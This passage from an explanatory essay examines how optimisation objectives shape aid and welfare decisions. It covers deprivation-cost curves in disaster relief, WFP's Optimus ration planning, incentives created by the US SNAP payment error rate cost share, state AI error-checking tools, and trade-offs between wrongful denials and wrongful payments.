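Another option is to rank the goals, first minimising deprivation and only then transport costs. Moreno, Alem and colleagues (2018) tested this in *An effective two-stage stochastic multi-trip location-transportation model with social concerns*, using data from the 2011 floods and landslides near Rio de Janeiro. They also tested minimising the sum of both costs, and found that counting deprivation either way spread aid more evenly between areas. In the two-camp example, ranking would send three loads to Far,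 spending an extra $300 to avoid $200 of deprivation. Ranking always produces a plan when money is short, but it would spend up to all the available money to reduce deprivation even slightly.

### Asking people what they would pay

The two-camp example assumed one dollar per squared day, and the best plan depends on that figure. Far should get one load at 33 cents and three at $3. Whoever sets the objective therefore needs a basis for choosing the curve.

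Researchers have mostly used surveys to estimate deprivation costs. Holguín-Veras, Amaya-Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Econometric estimation of deprivation cost functions*, produced the first estimates, for drinking water. They used contingent valuation, which involves describing a situation to people and asking what they would pay in it. According to Moreno and colleagues, an exponential curve best fitted the rise in water's value with the time people went without it. Cantillo, Serrano and colleagues, in *Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost in humanitarian relief operations*, instead inferred deprivation costs from the options people choose. Choosing may be easier for respondents than naming a sum. *Evaluating economic impacts of water deprivation* also used stated choices, and found that the benefit of delivering water on time was far above its normal market price.

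What a poor person would pay is limited by how much money they have. Someone with $3 cannot offer $20 for water, however thirsty they are, while a richer and less thirsty neighbour can. If planners relied on what each person would pay, they would send the water to the neighbour. Some evidence supports this concern. In *Implications of trust, preparedness, risk perceptions, and local context on deprivation costs*, Amaya, Serrano and colleagues found that socioeconomic characteristics influenced what people in Colombia and Ecuador would pay for water and food. Conventional benefit–cost analysis values outcomes by the income people would give up for them, and Ferranna, in *From benefit–cost analysis to social welfare*, argues that one of its chief limitations is that it neglects how benefits are distributed.

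The usual reply is to apply the same curve to everyone. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras do this for the practical reason that relief workers rarely have detailed information about individuals after a disaster, so they have to treat people as identical. A common curve also stops the richer neighbour from outbidding the poorer one. An alternative is to give more weight to a dollar from a poor person, since it is a bigger sacrifice for them.

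When planners use the same curve for everyone in a disaster, it determines who gets the water. Its height also affects how much they spend on relief, because they weigh deprivation against the cost of lorries and fuel. A curve estimated among poor people will probably be lower, so an agency that used local curves could spend less to relieve the same thirst in a poor country than in a rich one. Using one curve for all countries would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which curve to use.

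*A Novel Approach to Include Social Costs in Humanitarian Objective Functions* (Diehlmann, Hiemsch and colleagues, 2020) notes that published curves can differ by a factor of three or more, and shows how this can reverse a decision. In its example, a plane carrying bottled water can land in city A, which has 600 people, or city B, which has 200. Lorries then take the rest of the water to the other city.

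| | Land in A | Land in B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics cost | €560 | €280 |
| Deprivation cost | €1,114 | €1,377 |
| Social cost | €1,674 | €1,657 |
| Social cost with deprivation tripled | €3,902 | €4,411 |

Landing in B is better by €17 with the original curve, but landing in A is better by €509 with a curve three times as high.

They propose rescaling cost and deprivation, each from 0 for the best value to 1 for the worst, and letting the decision-maker choose an explicit weight. This makes the value judgement visible, but the rescaling discards the absolute size of the differences between options. With two options, one cheaper and the other causing less deprivation, each scores 0 on one measure and 1 on the other. Equal weights therefore always give a tie, whether the extra deprivation is an hour's thirst or a hundred deaths. A weight in euros per day of waiting is harder to agree on,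 but its meaning doesn't change with the options available.

Some researchers measure deprivation without putting a price on it. *Estimation of Deprivation Level Functions using a Numerical Rating Scale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) asked people to rate suffering on a numerical scale. This removes the direct effect of income, but people who had been through a disaster gave different ratings from those who had not, so the results depend on who is asked. The resulting curve was S-shaped, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. An objective function that used this curve could steer aid away from people who have waited longest, because another day would add little to their score. The curve may level off partly because the scale stops at 10. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) describes simpler measures, such as the share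 of households that lose a service for longer than they can tolerate.

Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras's model fits sudden disasters better than long-term food aid. It assumes that a delivery removes all the harm of waiting, although a young child who goes short of food for months may never make up the lost growth. It also counts any day when a camp has less than a full day's supply for everyone as a day without food. This would badly misstate the problem in a camp that has lived on nine-tenths of a ration for a year.

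### How Optimus plans a ration

WFP's Optimus tool is for these longer operations, and it relies mainly on floors. Planners used to fix the food basket first and then look for the cheapest way to deliver it. Optimus chooses the basket and the supply chain together, as Peters and colleagues explain:

1. The user enters the number of people at each delivery point and their daily needs for 11 nutrients.
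2. The solver chooses a ration, in grams of each food per person per day, that meets the nutrient target. Multiplying the ration by the number of people and days gives the amount of food each place needs.
3. It chooses where to buy each food (locally, in neighbouring countries or on the world market) and the route through ports and warehouses.
4. It can replace some deliveries with vouchers for specific foods at local shops. An extension also allows it to choose cash for some places.
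5. Among all the plans that meet the user's targets, it picks the cheapest.

The targets can include more than nutrition. A user might require 30 per cent of the food to come from local suppliers and all of it to arrive within three months.

Making these choices together can change which food is cheapest. In Nigeria, WFP had paid an average of $0.36 a kilogram for sorghum and $0.24 for wheat, but after transport and other costs, sorghum came to $0.86 and wheat to $0.87. Sorghum was also more cost-effective across all the nutrients.

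Staff can make rations more acceptable by setting limits, such as requiring at least 300 grams of rice a day or ruling out split peas. Local experts check each plan, and their objections become constraints in the next run. Peters and colleagues point out that switching to sorghum or millet makes no sense if people don't know how to prepare it. Staff can also ask for the effect of replacing a single food, which keeps the basket close to what people already receive. In one operation, replacing wheat with white maize would have cut costs by 26.5 per cent and slightly improved nutrition. This method depends on the experts knowing what people will eat. It fixes plans one objection at a time, much as Dantzig did with his diet, but the experts see the plan before anyone has to eat the food.

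The nutrient target also has a weakness, because Optimus measures nutrition with a simple average across nutrients. A score of 95 per cent could mean 95 per cent of every nutrient, or all of ten nutrients and only 45 per cent of the iron. Separate floors for the most important nutrients would prevent such a shortfall. Peters and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they are working on better measures with WFP's nutritionists.

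#### Iraq, Yemen and Mali

In Iraq, WFP used Optimus to redesign a family food parcel in response to funding shortfalls. The new parcel cost $11.54 per person per month instead of $13.13, a saving of 12 per cent, and supplied 1,841 kcal a day instead of 1,844. Both parcels covered 69 per cent of the nutrient gap. With 800,000 people receiving the parcel, WFP saved about $1.3 million a month, enough to feed another 109,000 people. Savings over 2016 and 2017 totalled more than $25 million. Peters and colleagues report positive feedback from recipients about the new foods and quantities, but give no survey figures.

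In Mali, a plan that delivered only food cost $20.22 per person per month. Allowing cash in some places reduced this by 13 per cent, to $17.65. About 53 per cent of people received cash under that plan, and their purchases covered an average of 73 per cent of their nutrient needs, compared with 100 per cent for people who received food. If the food-only plan also covered 100 per cent, allowing cash reduced average nutrition by about 14 per cent, and the cash plan provided no more nutrition per dollar.

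Cash may still be worthwhile. People may have spent it on things they needed more than vitamins, and it lets them choose in a way that food parcels don't. In another operation, the cheapest plan supplied 33 per cent of assistance through cash and vouchers, and raising this to 70 per cent added only 4.4 per cent to the cost. A manager can decide whether greater choice is worth that increase without assigning a monetary value to dignity.

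During the 2016 El Niño drought in southern Africa, the tool showed that if local and regional prices rose sharply, keeping to the original purchasing plan would cost up to $700,000 a month more than switching to imports.

According to WFP, its staff have used Optimus in 44 operations. In 2023 it cut costs in Haiti by $273,000. In Bangladesh, it led to higher spending. After an analysis showed that refugees needed fortified cereals, donors agreed to raise cash transfers by $0.50 per person per month so that the refugees could buy them.

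The $150 million in savings that *UN World Food Programme* reports covers all of the agency's planning work, which includes a supply chain dashboard and a system for combining data as well as SCOUT. WFP puts SCOUT's own savings at $2 million in 2024, from replanning stocks of a single commodity in West Africa, and $4.2 million in 2025. The agency projects that SCOUT could save more than $25 million a year at full scale.

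SCOUT's speed may matter more than its savings. It cut emergency supply planning from two weeks to one day, and WFP says replanning with SCOUT prevented a month-long break in nutrition programmes for 270,000 people in 2023. Including deprivation costs would assign a high value to preventing that break, which a count of dollars saved would leave out.

### When there isn't enough money for the full ration

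A funding shortfall forces an agency to reduce the ration, the number of people who receive it, or both. Optimus can't solve for the ration and the number of recipients at the same time, because multiplying one unknown by the other would make the problem nonlinear. Staff therefore run it with different rations and compare how many people each budget would feed.

WFP did this in Yemen in late 2015, when it was planning to expand from three million people to six million. With $55 million a month, it could feed four million people the existing ration. Feeding five million the same ration would cost $70 million a month. It could also feed five million for $55 million by cutting the ration to 80 per cent of energy needs and 90 per cent on the nutrient score. The comparison showed donors what an extra $15 million a month would buy. All of SCOUT's savings from 2024 and 2025 would cover a gap of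 that size for about 12 days.

Peters and colleagues say that WFP typically prefers giving everyone a less nutritious basket to giving fewer people a full one. Many recipients seem to agree. In Nigeria, most people whose views appear in CALP Network's *Rethinking vulnerability, fairness, and CVA targeting* thought it fairer to give everyone a smaller amount than to help only those in greatest need.

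The way harm grows with the shortfall can also support equal cuts. If harm rises with the square of the shortfall, taking a fifth off everyone's ration does one-fifth as much harm as cutting off one person in five. But this assumes everyone depends on the ration equally. A family with a shop can replace the missing food more easily than a widow with no income, so an equal cut may do more harm than one that protects her. Repeated equal cuts can also take everyone below what they need to stay healthy. An agency could set a floor for the ration in advance and decide who has priority if it can no longer afford that floor for everyone.

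The savings figures show little about how well people ate. Optimus calculates the nutrients in the food that WFP supplies. For cash, Peters and colleagues use records of what people bought and assume that they ate it. In Iraq, the parcel's nutrient content is known, but it is not known whether families sold or shared some of the food, or gave the children less. Finding out would take surveys of what households ate and measurements such as children's weight and haemoglobin, before and after the change, with comparison groups where possible.

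The same gap makes it hard to use savings figures to judge ration cuts in 2025 and 2026. A donor can't tell from SCOUT's $4.2 million in savings for 2025 whose rations shrank that year, by how much or for how long. The donor would need those details for each operation, along with the nutrition measurements, to tell whether cheaper planning had protected people from the cuts.

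## When the measured target is an error rate: US food benefits in 2025–2026

State agencies run SNAP, deciding who gets food benefits and how much, but the federal government has always paid for the benefits. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 changes that from October 2027, when each state's share of the cost will depend solely on its **payment error rate**, the percentage of benefits it over- or underpays. California households received $12.6 billion in benefits in 2025, so the highest share, 15 per cent, would cost the state $1.9 billion a year. With that much money at stake, lowering the rate becomes an objective in its own right, and several states have bought AI tools to help.

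The argument for charging states is that an agency that doesn't pay for its mistakes has little reason to spend money preventing them. USDA (2026) put the national error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said the figures were further proof that "state accountability is severely lacking in SNAP".

Little of this error is fraud, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026), a report from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the change. Overpayments came to 9.28 per cent of benefits and underpayments to 1.33 per cent. Most overpayments go to households that qualify for SNAP but get too much, and in 2023 state agencies' mistakes accounted for more than half of the overpaid money. This arguably helps the government's case, since a financial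 incentive might reduce an agency's own mistakes.

### What each state will owe

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States in this band in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% or more | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more (temporary exemption) | 0% | 6, plus the District of Columbia |

Fiscal 2028 begins on 1 October 2027. For that first year, a state can choose whether its bill depends on its 2025 or 2026 error rate. From 2029, each year's bill depends on the rate three years earlier, so the 2029 bill depends on the 2026 rate.

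An error rate of 13.33 per cent or more in 2025 postpones a state's first payment to 2029, and a rate that high in 2026 postpones it to 2030. According to *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Congress reportedly added this delay to win over the senators from Alaska, which has the highest error rate in the country at 23 per cent.

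The exemption penalises states that cut their error rates to below 13.33 per cent. Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York all did so between 2024 and 2025. New Jersey more than halved its rate, from 14.33 to 6.86 per cent, and may now owe about $100 million. Oregon, at 14.14 per cent in 2025, would owe about $250 million in 2029 if its 2026 rate were one percentage point lower. Corinth points out that a state could in theory avoid payment by letting its errors rise. But deliberately paying wrong amounts is illegal, and a state that tried this and stayed below the threshold would owe the full 15 per cent.

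The association of state human services agencies notes that older penalties for high error rates also remain in force (APHSA, 2025). In October 2026, the federal share of the cost of running SNAP fell from 50 to 25 per cent, leaving states with less money for the staff who prevent mistakes.

### What the formula counts

Federal law defines the rate as a fraction:

```
payment error rate = Σ f(Bi) / Σ Bi     (households receiving benefits)

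f(Bi) = 0              if household i is eligible and |Bi − Bi*| ≤ $58
f(Bi) = |Bi − Bi*|     otherwise
```

*Bi* is the monthly benefit that household *i* received, and *Bi\** is the benefit it should have received. Overpayments and underpayments both count as positive errors. If a household wasn't eligible, its whole benefit is an error, however small. For eligible households, auditors ignore errors of up to $58 a month, a tolerance that USDA updates every year.

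Some critics think the tolerance leaves too many errors out of the rate. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), an advocacy group, cites an analysis of 2013 data in which errors below the threshold made up 38 per cent of misspent benefits. The US House of Representatives passed a version of the 2025 bill with a section headed "Quality control zero tolerance", but the tolerance survived. The foundation also notes that states have falsified data to lower their rates. States audit their own cases first, and in 2017 the Department of Justice found that at least three, including Alaska and Virginia, had falsified their data.

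More seriously, both sums leave out households that receive no benefits. If a state wrongly refuses a family entitled to $300 a month, the family appears in neither sum. The Food Research & Action Center, or FRAC (2026), gives the extreme case of a state that refused every applicant and so made no payment errors. That state's error rate would be undefined because it paid no benefits, but a state that enrolled one household and paid it correctly would have an error rate of zero.

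### Which households lower the rate

It doesn't follow that a state should turn everyone away. Corinth shows that the rate is a weighted average of each household's error as a share of its benefit. Enrolling another household therefore lowers the rate if:

```
expected error / benefit < state's current payment error rate
```

In a hypothetical state with a 10 per cent error rate, two eligible applicants are each due $300 a month. One is a pensioner with a fixed income. The agency expects an average error of $6 in her case, or 2 per cent, so enrolling her lowers the rate. The other is a warehouse worker whose hours change every week and whose cousin sometimes lives with him. The agency expects an average error of $45 in his case, or 15 per cent, so enrolling him raises the rate, although he is just as entitled to the benefit.

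The formula therefore encourages states to enrol people whose circumstances are easy to prove. Corinth suggests that these will include some of the neediest people not yet in the programme, because they clearly qualify for large benefits. That is plausible for people with no income, but less so for people with irregular work or unsettled living arrangements, who are often poor too.

The test also gets stricter as a state improves. A household with an expected error of 8 per cent lowers the rate in a state at 10 per cent but raises it once the state reaches 7 per cent. A state trying to get below 6 per cent therefore has reason to avoid more and more eligible households as it approaches the target. Better checking can offset this by reducing the expected error in difficult cases, but it takes staff time, and the law also cuts federal funding for staff.

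### Why overpaying scores better than underpaying

The formula also treats two mistakes of the same size differently, because an overpayment increases the denominator and an underpayment reduces it. Corinth illustrates this with a state that has only one household, entitled to $300. The last column shows his proposed correction, which divides by the benefits households should have received.

| Amount paid | Counted error | Current formula | Corrected formula |
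|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $100 | 25% | 33% |
| $200 | $100 | 50% | 33% |
| $358 | $0 | 0% | 0% |

The gap is smaller in a real state, where one household barely affects the total. If the average benefit is $300 and the state's rate is 10 per cent, underpaying a household by $100 raises the rate as much as overpaying it by $122. At a rate of 15 per cent, the equivalent overpayment is $135.

If a state makes other errors, overpaying slightly even gives it a lower error rate than paying the exact amount. Suppose a state pays $300 a month to each of 1,000 households, of which 900 are entitled to exactly that amount and 100 are entitled to nothing. Its errors are $30,000 out of $300,000, or 10 per cent, so it has to cover 15 per cent of its benefits, or $45,000. If it paid each of the 900 eligible households $58 too much, its counted errors would still be $30,000, but its total benefits would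 rise to $352,200. The error rate would drop to 8.5 per cent, and the state would owe 10 per cent of the larger total, about $35,000. It would save nearly $10,000 by overpaying households $52,200, most of it federal money.

States are unlikely to do this on purpose, because it would be illegal. But software set only to minimise the payment error rate would select those extra $58 payments, just as Dantzig's diet program selected vinegar.

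With Corinth's correction, the rate in this example would be $30,000 out of $270,000, or 11.1 per cent, with or without the extra payments. Auditors already work out the correct benefit for every household they sample, so the change would need no new data. Congress might have good reason to penalise underpayments more, since an underpaid family can run short of food, but an explicit weight on underpayments would be clearer than a side effect of the denominator. The correction still wouldn't count families that a state wrongly refuses, because they would remain outside both sums.

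### How chance affects the bill

Auditors can check only a sample of cases. In 2023 they reviewed 45,467 cases from a caseload of 22.2 million households, and federal reviewers then rechecked about a third of the reviewed cases. The number of rechecks per state ranged from 155 in Delaware to 428 in Wisconsin.

Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, examine what such small samples mean for state budgets. The standard error of a state's rate, which measures how much the rate varies by chance from sample to sample, averages about 1.1 percentage points. A typical 95 per cent confidence interval therefore spans about 4.4 points, while the middle bands in the law are two points wide. A state with an official rate of 8.5 per cent would owe twice the share of one at 7.1 per cent, though auditors can't reliably tell the two rates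 apart.

They treat each state's estimated rate for 2023 as its true rate and calculate how often a new sample would put it in a different band. Montana would have had a 52 per cent chance of paying 5 per cent of its benefits and a 48 per cent chance of paying nothing. California's rate was close to 13.33 per cent, so it would have had a 47.5 per cent chance of paying 15 per cent (more than $2 billion) and a 52.1 per cent chance of paying nothing.

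The older penalties allow for this uncertainty. A state faces one only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above 105 per cent of the national rate for two years in a row. But the law bases the cost share on the estimate itself.

Bauer and Schanzenbach say that changes in a state's error rate from year to year are more likely to reflect luck than better or worse administration. This is compatible with Corinth's finding that states' 2024 rates explain 76 per cent of the variation in their 2025 rates. States' rates range from about 2 to 23 per cent, so South Dakota will reliably have a lower rate than Alaska, but most states' rates change very little from one year to the next.

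Corinth found that error rates changed by less than one point in 52 per cent of states and by less than two points in 77 per cent. If no state's true accuracy had changed, a standard error of 1.1 points would produce changes that small in about 48 and 80 per cent of states, so most of the movement could be chance. New Jersey's fall of more than seven points is too large for chance to explain.

This makes bills hard to plan for, but a state still gains on average by lowering its rate. Suppose a state pays $1 billion in benefits and has a true error rate of 9 per cent. It has about a 64 per cent chance of a $100 million bill, an 18 per cent chance of a $50 million bill and an 18 per cent chance of a $150 million bill. Cutting the true rate to 8.5 per cent would reduce the average bill by about $12 million, though it wouldn't guarantee a smaller bill in any one year.

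### Did the incentive shrink the programme?

Between June 2025 and April 2026, the number of households receiving SNAP fell by 9.9 per cent, even as unemployment rose from 4.1 to 4.3 per cent. FRAC blames states' efforts to cut their error rates. It says states are refusing eligible people or driving them away, and calls the policy "a textbook case of bad incentives".

Arizona is the strongest example for that view. The state set out to get its error rate below 6 per cent, and its caseload halved. Bergh and Rosenbaum describe how it laid off hundreds of eligibility workers and then demanded more documents from applicants. Some applicants said they had to get a signed statement from someone confirming that they lived alone. Others couldn't get through by phone for their required interview. Arizona has since stopped requiring everyone to prove who lives with them.

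Corinth tested whether the same thing was happening elsewhere. The exemption and the 6 per cent threshold gave some states a much stronger reason than others to lower their rates in 2026, so he compared caseloads across three groups:

| Error rate in 2024 | Incentive to cut errors in 2026 | Number of states | Average change in caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Weaker | 8 | −7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | Strongest | 33 | −10.3% (−9.0% without Arizona) |
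| Above 13.33% | Weakest | 10, including the District of Columbia | −7.2% |

The averages differ in the direction critics would expect, but the differences are not statistically significant. When Corinth gave larger states more weight, the differences disappeared and, if anything, the states with the weakest incentive lost the most households.

This is good evidence against the idea that states cut their caseloads in proportion to what they stood to save. But the test compares states with one another, so, as Corinth says, it can't detect a response they all share. A shared response is plausible because the exemption is temporary. The error rate for the year that began in October 2026 will determine every state's bill in 2030, so exempt states also needed to start lowering theirs. Georgia had one of the highest rates in both years, yet it now makes most households renew their eligibility twice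 as often.

The groups are also small, so the test could miss a real difference of about two percentage points, or about 200,000 households in a caseload of ten million.

Several other changes happened at the same time. Scripps News' *Trump-backed SNAP changes lead to sharp cuts in food assistance* (2026) attributes the fall to new work rules, stricter eligibility checks and administrative backlogs. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–21* (2025) extended the work rules to people up to the age of 64 and exempts parents only if they have a child under 14. It also removed some refugees and asylum seekers from SNAP. Caseloads were already falling slowly before the law passed.

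These explanations overlap, because a state may have introduced stricter checks to reduce its error rate. Corinth cites a survey of 39 states in which 74 per cent had revised their interviews and added more probing questions. Such questions can make payments more accurate but can also discourage people from applying. It isn't yet clear how much of the national fall comes from the cost share.

The latest error rates also don't show whether states have become more accurate in response to the law. APHSA (2026) points out that it passed near the end of fiscal 2025, so that year's figures mainly reflect how states worked before it.

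### A separate error rate for denials

Federal auditors use a separate measure, the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), for cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended benefits. They check a sample of these cases for errors in how the state handled them. The national rate was 43.81 per cent in fiscal 2024, about four times the payment error rate.

USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains that CAPER counts a case as an error if the state made the wrong decision, sent a late or unclear notice, or broke a procedural rule. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* confirms that an unclear notice counts as an error even when the denial was correct. FRAC, which calls CAPER roughly a measure of access, misreads the rates above 50 per cent in 14 states as meaning that more than half of eligible applicants and participants there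 wrongly lost or were refused benefits.

According to USDA's breakdown for 2023, when the overall rate was 44.5 per cent, the decision itself was inaccurate in 17 per cent of cases. Notices were inaccurate in 18 per cent and unclear in 15 per cent, and the state acted late in 13 per cent. These categories overlap. A confusing notice can do harm by stopping a family from appealing, but it is different from refusing someone who qualifies.

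Even the 17 per cent is a share of denials, so it doesn't give the share of eligible people who go without benefits. Suppose a state approves 600 applicants, all of them eligible, and refuses 400. If 17 per cent of the refusals are wrong, the state has turned away 68 of 668 eligible applicants, or about 10 per cent.

CAPER also misses some people who lose access to benefits. If an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the compulsory interview, the state records a failure to complete the interview and the denial counts as correct. People who give up before applying don't appear in the figures. So CAPER understates lost access, even though it greatly overstates wrong decisions. The share of inaccurate decisions is more useful than the headline rate, but it is probably an underestimate in a state like Arizona, where people struggled to reach the agency by phone.

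States pay nothing extra for a high CAPER, so the cost share puts a heavy weight on payment errors and none on wrongful denials. USDA does require a corrective plan from states whose CAPER is above the national average, and it paid bonuses for good performance, including a low CAPER, until Congress abolished them in 2018.

In principle, one formula could count both. In the earlier example of 1,000 households, suppose the state also wrongly refused 100 families, each entitled to $300. Counting each refusal as a $300 underpayment would raise the corrected error rate from 11.1 to 20 per cent. Auditors already review a sample of denials, but they would have to estimate how much each refused family should have received.

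### The AI tools that states bought

Rebecca Plevin's report for Proof News, *As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help*, investigates states' new software. *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), a Marketplace radio programme featuring Plevin, describes the systems as untested. Blake's Newsweek article, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, also reports her main findings.

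| State | Error rate, 2025 | Possible bill, fiscal 2028 | Tool | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 9.89% | $300 million | MiCARA | $12 million for all IT in its plan |
| Nevada | 6.22% | $50 million | SAS Payment Integrity | About $1 million |
| West Virginia | 6.69% | $30 million | SAS Payment Integrity | Nearly $900,000 |
| Florida | 12.97% | $900 million | Machine learning | $4 million approved |

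The software costs little compared with these possible bills. SAS, the data company that sells the system in Nevada and West Virginia, has used the penalties in its marketing. An employee who spent three months visiting dozens of states said such software had gone from a "nice-to-have" to a "must-have".

#### Michigan

The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for mistakes and inconsistencies in a case before staff approve it. It runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, according to a letter from the ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil liberties group that has asked the state for records on the tool. MiCARA is part of a larger plan that also includes $10 million for staff and overtime, $6 million for the consultancy McKinsey and $5 million for an advertising campaign, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower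 SNAP payment error rate*.

David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that MiCARA had carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors. He called this "a massive improvement". The potential errors average less than $9 per review. If the average benefit were $300 a month, a 9.89 per cent error rate would mean about $30 of error per household. The comparison is rough, because some errors arise only after approval, when a family's income changes, but it suggests that the tool finds only a modest share of the errors. Some of the potential errors it found may also not be real.

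Michigan hasn't disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case that was correct, so it is unclear whether the $150,000 came from a few hundred accurate warnings or from thousands that were mostly wrong. Each false warning takes up a caseworker's time and may delay a family's food.

#### Nevada, West Virginia and Florida

Nevada's SAS system gives each potential error a risk score so that staff can check the most doubtful cases first. SAS says the system helped staff find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months. A 5 per cent share of benefits would cost Nevada about $50 million, so the state pays out roughly $1 billion a year, or $83 million a month. The overpayments are about 0.16 per cent of benefits, while Nevada's error rate was 0.22 points too high to avoid a bill.

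That improvement is small but may still be worth buying. If Nevada's true rate is 6.22 per cent and its standard error matches the national average, it has about a 42 per cent chance of an official rate below 6 per cent. Lowering the true rate by 0.16 percentage points raises that chance to about 48 per cent, which cuts each year's bill by nearly $3 million on average. A $1 million system can therefore pay for itself even if its effect is too small for auditors to detect, which helps explain why states buy such tools before anyone has tested them.

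West Virginia expects its version to be fully operational by early 2027, too late to affect the 2026 error rate, so the system can only help with bills from fiscal 2030 onwards. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) reports that Florida lawmakers approved $4 million for machine learning and that Democratic members of Congress from the state questioned the plan. The members accepted that the state had to act quickly but called AI a "relatively unproven technology" for finding SNAP errors.

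#### Help for caseworkers or another hurdle

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say their tools assist staff and don't decide cases. Michigan's department says eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Nevada says its system has caused no wrongful denials or delays.

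Checking before payment can also help families directly. Households usually have to repay extra benefits, even when the agency made the mistake, so they are better off if staff catch an overpayment before it goes out. A tool that finds underpayments would get people more food. States have good reason to look for those too, because an underpayment raises the error rate more than an overpayment of the same size, but the result SAS reported from Nevada covers only overpayments.

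Critics doubt that human review is enough protection. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates worry there is little evidence of safeguards. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the ACLU worries about giving this work to a technology known to make mistakes. An earlier automated system in Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

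The incentive could also distort how staff respond to a correct warning. A caseworker who sees one can approve the benefit, refuse it or ask for more proof. Approving it risks a payment error, while asking for more proof does not. If the family can't provide the proof, the agency can close the case without adding to its payment error rate. Even a caseworker who makes every decision personally may therefore turn away more eligible people than before.

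Nevada shows why it will be hard to tell whether this happens. Besides adopting the new technology, the state began requiring proof of rent and utility costs and reviewing eligibility twice a year instead of once, according to The Nevada Independent. Its caseload fell by 18.6 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, nearly twice the national decline. No published work separates the effect of the software from the effects of the paperwork, the work rules or the local economy.

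Some agencies are trying tools that don't score families. Government Executive (2026) describes one that answers caseworkers' questions about policy, such as how a change in income affects a benefit, and cites the rules it relies on. The caseworker still decides who is eligible. MDHHS's *SNAP Payment Error Rate* lists misapplied policy among the main causes of error in Michigan, along with mistakes in income and expenses and delays in gathering proof. Better answers about policy should prevent some wrongful denials as well as some wrong payments, although only preventing wrong payments would lower the state's bill.

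## Wrongful denial against wrongful payment

Eligibility checks can make two kinds of error. An **exclusion error** is refusing or removing someone who is entitled to a benefit, and an **inclusion error** is paying someone who is not entitled, or paying too much. The US payment error rate leaves out refusals, so a state can't use it to find the point where a stricter check starts to do more harm than good. To find that point, officials have to estimate both errors and decide how much worse one is than the other.

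### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a programme supports 100,000 households, 5,000 of which are not entitled. Software gives each household a risk score from 0 to 100, and the agency stops the benefit of any household that scores at or above a chosen threshold. Some ineligible households score low and some entitled ones score high, so every threshold leads the agency to pay some households wrongly and deny others wrongly.

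| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Wrongful payments stopped | Wrongful denials | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40% | 0.5% | 2,000 | 475 | 4.2 |
| 70 | 60% | 2% | 3,000 | 1,900 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 80% | 6% | 4,000 | 5,700 | 0.7 |

The detection rate is the share of ineligible households that the check catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of entitled households that it wrongly flags. If *q* is the share of households that are ineligible, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

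```
break-even ratio = wrongful payments stopped / wrongful denials
                 = (q × d) / ((1 − q) × f)
```

At a threshold of 70, the check does net harm if a wrongful denial is more than 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment. At 50, it does net harm even if the two are equally bad.

Because 95,000 households are entitled, even a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent means that 39 per cent of the households flagged at a threshold of 70 are entitled. That share rises when ineligible households are rarer. If they made up only 3 per cent of the total, the same threshold would stop 1,800 wrongful payments and cause 1,940 wrongful denials.

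An overall ratio can also hide a bad decision at the margin. An official who considers a denial 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment could defend a threshold of 70, since the check still does slightly more good than harm overall. But by her own standard she should have left the threshold at 90, because lowering it to 70 stops only 1,000 more wrongful payments and denies another 1,425 entitled households.

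The agency could also visit flagged households before stopping any payments. If the visits correctly identify every ineligible household and clear nine in ten of the entitled ones, wrongful denials at a threshold of 70 fall from 1,900 to 190, and the break-even ratio rises to nearly 16. The agency would have to make 4,900 visits, which is a lot given that it bought the software because it was short of staff.

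In food programmes, a wrongful denial is probably worse than a wrongful payment in most cases. A wrongful payment costs the public the value of a ration, while a refused family may go hungry, and the harm grows the longer the family waits. But if a programme has a fixed number of places and a queue, each ineligible household that gets a place keeps an entitled one out. A wrongful payment then causes a wrongful denial, so the two errors are much closer to equally bad. The Indian government relies on this argument to defend its identity checks.

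### Fingerprints at the ration shop

India's Public Distribution System supplies free or subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local dealers. Some of the grain never reaches the people it is meant for, a loss known as leakage. To reduce leakage, the government linked ration cards to Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number tied to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph. It also had dealers check customers' fingerprints on a machine.

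Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, tested this reform in 132 blocks, or sub-districts, of the eastern state of Jharkhand. The state introduced compulsory fingerprint checks in 87 blocks, chosen at random, and left the other 45 without them until May 2017. In early 2017, the researchers surveyed households in both groups about what they had received and compared the answers with the grain the government had sent to dealers.

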